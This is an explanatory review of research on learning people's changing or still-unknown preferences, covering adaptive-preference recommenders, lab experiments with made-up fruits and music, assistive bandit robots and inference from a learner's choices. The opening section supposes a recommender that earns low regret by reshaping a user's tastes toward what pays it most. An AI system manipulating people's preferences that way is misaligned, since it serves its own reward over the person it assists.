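Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, study a recommender system that shows a user several items each round. Her chance of picking each one depends on her past picks, with recent ones counting more. If her preference for an item grows roughly in proportion to her familiarity with it, and her memory is long but fades, the system can learn to do about as well as almost any fixed mix of items. They also show that when preferences can depend on past choices in any way, even calculating the best mix that sustains itself is computationally intractable in general.

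Regret in their model measures the system's reward for what the user picks, not her enjoyment. A restaurant that earns most from salad could therefore achieve low regret by teaching the newcomer to like salad. If her tastes are fixed, we can say that this makes her worse off whenever she would have enjoyed curry more. If her tastes depend partly on the menu, we need another standard, such as whether she would have agreed to the change had she known about it.

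## People who are still finding out what they like

Researchers usually can't tell how well someone trying new dishes is learning what she likes, because nobody knows how much she would have liked the dishes she didn't try. Delaney and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning people's tastes. In a 2018 online experiment, 646 people chose among ten made-up fruits. Each fruit had a fixed value in points, which participants didn't know at first, and the researchers paid them for the points they earned.

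### Made-up fruits with assigned values

In each round, participants had a budget of three or six units to spend on bread or fruit. Bread was always available and worth 65 points a unit. Each fruit was available in a quarter or a half of the rounds, and its true value was between 50 and 80 points. Participants began with a guess of each fruit's value, equal to the true value plus a random error of up to 25 points for some people and up to 49 for others. Eating one unit of a fruit revealed its true value. The game lasted 10 or 20 rounds.

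By the end of the long game, people had tried about 87% of the goods. Half the participants had tried every good, compared with 16% in the short game. Three-quarters tried nothing new in the last five rounds of the long game, so at least a quarter still had untried goods and left them untried in those rounds. Delaney and colleagues infer that some goods would stay untried even in an endless game. The slowdown is only weak evidence for this, because a discovery in round 18 can benefit the player for just two more rounds, so a sensible player would also stop trying new goods by then.

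They also calculated the lowest guess at which a fruit is still worth trying. Their formula assumes that the participant knows the range of values and will later choose only between this fruit and bread. With a budget of three, 20 rounds, errors of up to 25 and a fruit on sale a quarter of the time, this limit is about 44 in the first round and 55 in the last. So early in the game, it was worth trying a fruit that looked 20 points worse than bread. By this standard, 66% of people in the long game and 33% in the short game had tried everything they should have.

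Participants were least likely to try fruits that were rarely on sale or had low starting guesses. They were about 11 percentage points more likely to have tried a fruit if it was on sale half the time rather than a quarter of the time. When the errors were small, each extra 10 points on the starting guess raised the chance of trying a fruit by about 7 percentage points. Larger errors made people more willing to try fruits with low guesses and less willing to try those with high ones. In the researchers' regression, the effect changes direction at a guess of about 65, the value of bread. This makes sense, because a fruit that looks worse than bread is worth eating only if the guess is too low.

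The starting guesses were right on average, but after 20 rounds people's beliefs about the fruits they had never tried were about 15 points too low. Like a greedy learner, they had tried the fruits they overrated and corrected those guesses, but had not tried the ones they underrated. About a third of participants had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but had missed at least one that was better.

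In the last round, people earned 90.7% of the best possible score in the short game and 95.4% in the long one. For comparison, someone who ate only bread would have averaged about 89% with these values and frequencies. People also lost points for reasons other than undiscovered tastes. In about 6% of rounds they earned nothing because they didn't choose an affordable basket within a minute, and in 21% of choices they took a fruit they knew to be worse than another one on sale. The untried fruits are therefore better evidence of incomplete learning than the lost points.

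*A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) concludes, like the earlier theory of incomplete learning, that a rational person may never learn some of her tastes. She is less likely to learn her taste for a good if she is impatient, risk averse, poor or short-lived, or if the good is rare, expensive, sold only in large quantities or unpromising at first.

The result depends on a minimum taste, the amount of a good a person must consume before she learns anything from it. Delaney and colleagues assume such a minimum in an earlier version of the theory. If one grain of rice told the newcomer how much she would like a curry, she could try every dish on the menu at almost no cost. The problem should be worst for things like houses and jobs, where even the smallest trial is large. The experiment didn't test this because it kept the minimum taste and prices fixed, and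 it didn't measure patience or attitudes to risk.

Assigning values lets researchers compare each choice with the truth, which they can't do with real food, but it also removes much of what makes real tastes hard to learn. People learned a fruit's exact value from one unit, the software kept a record of it, and the tenth unit was worth as much as the first. The researchers also set the values before anyone tried the fruit, so the experiment can't show whether people find their real tastes or form them. It shows how people sample when they know they have fixed tastes to discover.

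### Real music and real ratings

*Learning by consuming in the lab* (Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used real music instead. In each of 50 rounds, 140 participants chose one of four styles, listened to a random one-minute piece in that style, and rated it on a ten-point scale. About half chose among familiar styles, such as rap and classical, and the rest among traditional music from Africa, America, Asia and Europe. Each style is an arm of a bandit, and the random choice of piece makes the feedback noisy.

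In this model, a listener updates her estimate for a style by Bayes' rule after each piece, as in adaptive utility. Her enjoyment also includes a term α/(1 + n), where n is the number of pieces she has heard in that style, so if α is positive, her enjoyment falls with repetition. Before each choice, she adds a random amount to her predicted enjoyment of each style and picks the style with the highest total. The typical size of this random amount started out larger for unfamiliar music and halved about every 13 rounds, compared with every 19 for familiar music. It was also several times larger for people who scored highest on openness, a personality trait, than for those who scored lowest.

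People's choices became more concentrated after the first dozen rounds, as we would expect if they were learning. With unfamiliar music, they moved away from the Asian pieces, which they liked least. But in 61.5% of choices with unfamiliar music and 44.7% with familiar music, they still passed over the style the model predicted they would enjoy most. Someone choosing at random among four styles would pass it over 75% of the time.

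Some of this apparent exploration may be a taste for variety. The model's satiation term depends on the total number of pieces a listener has heard in a style, not on how recently she heard them. If she wants a change after three jazz pieces in a row and later goes back to jazz, she therefore appears to be choosing at random. The researchers also inferred people's initial expectations from how often they said they listened to each style, without asking how much they expected to enjoy it.

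Exploring didn't clearly lead to higher ratings. With familiar music, people who spread their early choices more widely gave an average rating of 5.68 over the whole experiment, compared with 5.43 for the others. With unfamiliar music, both groups averaged 4.87. Exploring may not have caused the difference for familiar music, because participants chose how much to explore, and those who enjoy many kinds of music may explore more.

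### Helping someone who is still learning

The newcomer's lunch app has to help a person who sometimes asks for a dish just to learn whether she likes it. Chan and colleagues call this problem the *assistive multi-armed bandit*. Each round has three steps.

1. The person asks for an option, based on the rewards she has received so far.
2. The robot sees her request and chooses an option, which may be a different one.
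3. The person gets the option the robot chose and sees the reward. The robot doesn't see it.

If the newcomer already knew her tastes and only made occasional mistakes when ordering, the app could serve the dish she had requested most often. Suppose she asks for curry 70% of the time, soup 20% and salad 10%. Chan and colleagues' bound would then limit her total regret to 3.2, however long she stayed. Her case is much easier than an ordinary bandit problem, where regret has to keep growing.

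The same app can do lasting harm to someone who is still learning. Suppose the newcomer's first curry is overcooked and she rates it 0.2. From then on she asks for soup, except at one lunch in ten, when she picks a dish at random. On her own, she would get curry about once every 30 lunches and eventually discover that she had underrated it. But the app treats her rare requests for curry as slips and serves soup instead. She never tastes curry again, so she keeps asking for soup, and each request makes the app more confident that soup is her favourite. She loses 0.2 at every lunch and would have been better off without the app.

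Chan and colleagues prove a similar result for a purely greedy learner with two options, one of which has a known value. If the robot always picks her most frequent request, she and the robot have a positive probability of settling on the worse option for good. They fix this by having the robot explore on her behalf. For example, the app could serve each dish in turn at lunches 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the perfect squares, and her most frequent request at all others. This uses only 31 of the first 1,000 lunches and 100 of the first 10,000, but the trials never stop, so her average rating for each dish approaches its true value. As long as she asks most often for the dish with the highest average, the regret per lunch falls to zero.

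A person who learns badly can be easier to help than one who learns well. Suppose curry pleases the newcomer 80% of the time, soup 60% and salad 30%. She follows a rule called *win-stay, lose-shift*: she asks for the same dish again after a pleasing lunch and for a random other dish after a disappointing one. On her own, she would eat curry only 56% of the time in the long run, because she switches to another dish after every disappointing curry. She would have about 14 fewer pleasing lunches per hundred than if she always ate curry.

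However, the app can still learn what she likes from her requests, because she asks for the same dish again if she liked it and for a different one if she didn't. It can treat each request as a rating of the previous lunch instead of following it as an order. This gives it the same information as an ordinary bandit algorithm, so it can achieve the lowest possible regret.

Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people, who chose among four options for 50 rounds and received a reward of 0 or 1 each time. They trained a neural network to assist each type of learner. With this help, the regret of learners using win-stay, lose-shift fell from about 7.3 to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy.

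They then paired each robot with people whose strategies it hadn't trained for. The table shows how much total reward the person gained or lost compared with having no help.

| Person's actual strategy | Robot assumes the correct strategy | Robot assumes epsilon-greedy | Robot assumes she knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
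| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| A noisy form of UCB | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

A robot that assumed the person already knew her tastes made four of the five learners worse off. A robot that assumed she was epsilon-greedy helped every learner except the one that used the Gittins index, which was already close to optimal. Even the robot trained to help the Gittins learner reduced that learner's reward, because the training was imperfect, whereas a robot that simply obeyed her would have done no harm. The robot trained for the Gittins learner also harmed three of the other four learners.

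In another version, the robot decided in each round whether to choose an option itself or let the person choose. It learned to try options for her at first, then to watch what she chose, and finally to pick what seemed to be her favourite. A robot that assumed she already knew her tastes skipped the first stage.

The robot can't identify the best option unless the person's requests contain enough information about it. Among a dozen strategies, those whose first five requests revealed more about the best option tended to have lower regret when the robot helped (a correlation of −0.82). Random requests reveal little, so someone who chooses as erratically as the music listeners could be hard to help. Chan and colleagues didn't test real people, who may follow strategies that no one has considered.

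### What her choices reveal to an observer

An observer who can only watch the newcomer has a harder task than the app, because he can't serve her a second curry. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how much he can learn without seeing her rewards. They begin by assuming only that her total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so her average regret approaches zero.

This is enough for him to do nearly as well as she does. Each day, he can predict that the dish she chose yesterday is the best one. If utilities are between 0 and 1, his total regret from acting on these predictions would exceed hers by at most 1. If her regret over 100 lunches is 9, his is at most 10. In tasks with several situations, he copies her last action in each one, which adds at most 1 to the gap per situation.

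But he may learn nothing about the utilities of the other dishes. Suppose she orders curry every day from the first. She has no regret whether soup is worth 0.6 or 0.1, and her choices are the same in both cases, so no method can distinguish them. If the observer has to estimate all her utilities every day, his total error can therefore grow in proportion to the number of days.

The observer can learn more from a *Boltzmann learner*, who chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β · û), where û is her current estimate of its utility. This rule extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that β is constant, that her estimates approach the true utilities, and that their total error grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The observer can then work out the gaps between her utilities from how often she chooses each option, as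 the lunch app did from her answers to comparisons.

With β = 5, the newcomer would eventually order curry 69% of the time, soup 25% and salad 6%. If her total error grows like √T, the observer's grows at about the same rate, so his average error per round approaches zero. His error bound also contains a factor of one over the share of her rarest choice, so he learns slowly about dishes she almost never orders.

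This information comes from mistakes she never stops making. Even when she knows her utilities perfectly, she orders soup a quarter of the time and loses about 0.08 per lunch on average. Her regret therefore grows in proportion to T, which the earlier assumption ruled out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the Boltzmann rule describes an inability to choose the best option consistently, and is not in itself a model of exploration.

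They also conjecture that an observer of a Boltzmann learner can predict her eventual choice probabilities with a total error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, of at most order β√(NT), where N is the number of options. A second conjecture gives a similar bound for tasks with several situations. If true, the conjectures would also give the observer a guarantee for finding the best option. A weaker guarantee already follows from the result about utilities, because if every estimate is within e of the truth, the option that looks best is at most 2e worse than the best one. The conjectured bounds would improve on this by removing the factor for rare choices. All these results assume that the learner sees her exact rewards, and it is an open question whether they extend to noisy rewards like the newcomer's.

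An observer who knows the learner's exploration rule can also learn utilities from someone whose average regret vanishes. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, show how to do this for successive elimination and UCB. Take the earlier example of successive elimination over 1,000 lunches with high noise, in which the newcomer drops soup after 346 plates. At that point, the ranges around her averages for curry and soup have just separated, so the averages differ by about

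2σ · √(2 · ln(1,000)/346) = 0.2.

She drops salad after 56 plates, and the same calculation gives a gap of 0.5. The observer has worked out how much she likes the dishes from the days she gave up on them, without seeing any ratings. These estimates still contain the errors in her averages, with a standard error of about 0.04 for the first gap and 0.09 for the second.

Not every rule reveals this much. If she uses explore-then-commit with a trial period fixed in advance, the observer sees which dish she prefers but not by how much. Guo and colleagues also prove that, whatever rule she uses, the observer's error in estimating an option can't in general fall faster than 1/√n, where n is the expected number of times she tries it. An efficient learner tries poor options only about log T times in T lunches, so he learns about them slowly. If she stays for a million lunches instead of a thousand,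 log T only doubles, and the lower limit on his error shrinks by a factor of only about 1.4.

For tasks with several steps, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) assumes that the learner improves by adjusting her policy in the direction that raises her expected reward fastest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also assumes that these adjustments are small and that the observer knows their size. These assumptions are easier to justify for software than for people.

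Instead of her true utilities, the observer can try to recover what she currently believes about them. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, do this for rules similar to Thompson sampling. In these rules, the probability of choosing an option is

v((average − κ)/s),

where s is the standard error of the learner's average for that option, v is an increasing function such as the cumulative bell curve, and κ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The standard error depends only on σ and the number of trials. An observer who knows σ can therefore calculate s, reverse the function v, and find the differences between her averages, since κ cancels out.

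After the 32 lunches in the earlier example, a newcomer using Thompson sampling with high noise would choose curry 56% of the time, soup 39% and salad 5%. Reversing the bell curve gives gaps of about 0.07 between curry and soup and 0.43 between curry and salad. These are close to the gaps in her averages, 0.05 and 0.40, even though Thompson sampling follows the formula only approximately. The method correctly shows that she sees little difference between curry and soup, although the true gap is 0.2. An app with this information could serve her more of both dishes until she found the difference.

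The method stops working once she has settled on a favourite. If she orders curry almost every time, her choices would look nearly the same whether she likes salad slightly less or much less. The observer also needs her choice probabilities, which a single choice doesn't reveal. In one of their simulations, Petriconi and colleagues estimated these probabilities from a learner that made between 500 and 2,000 choices before each update of its beliefs, whereas the newcomer updates hers after every lunch.
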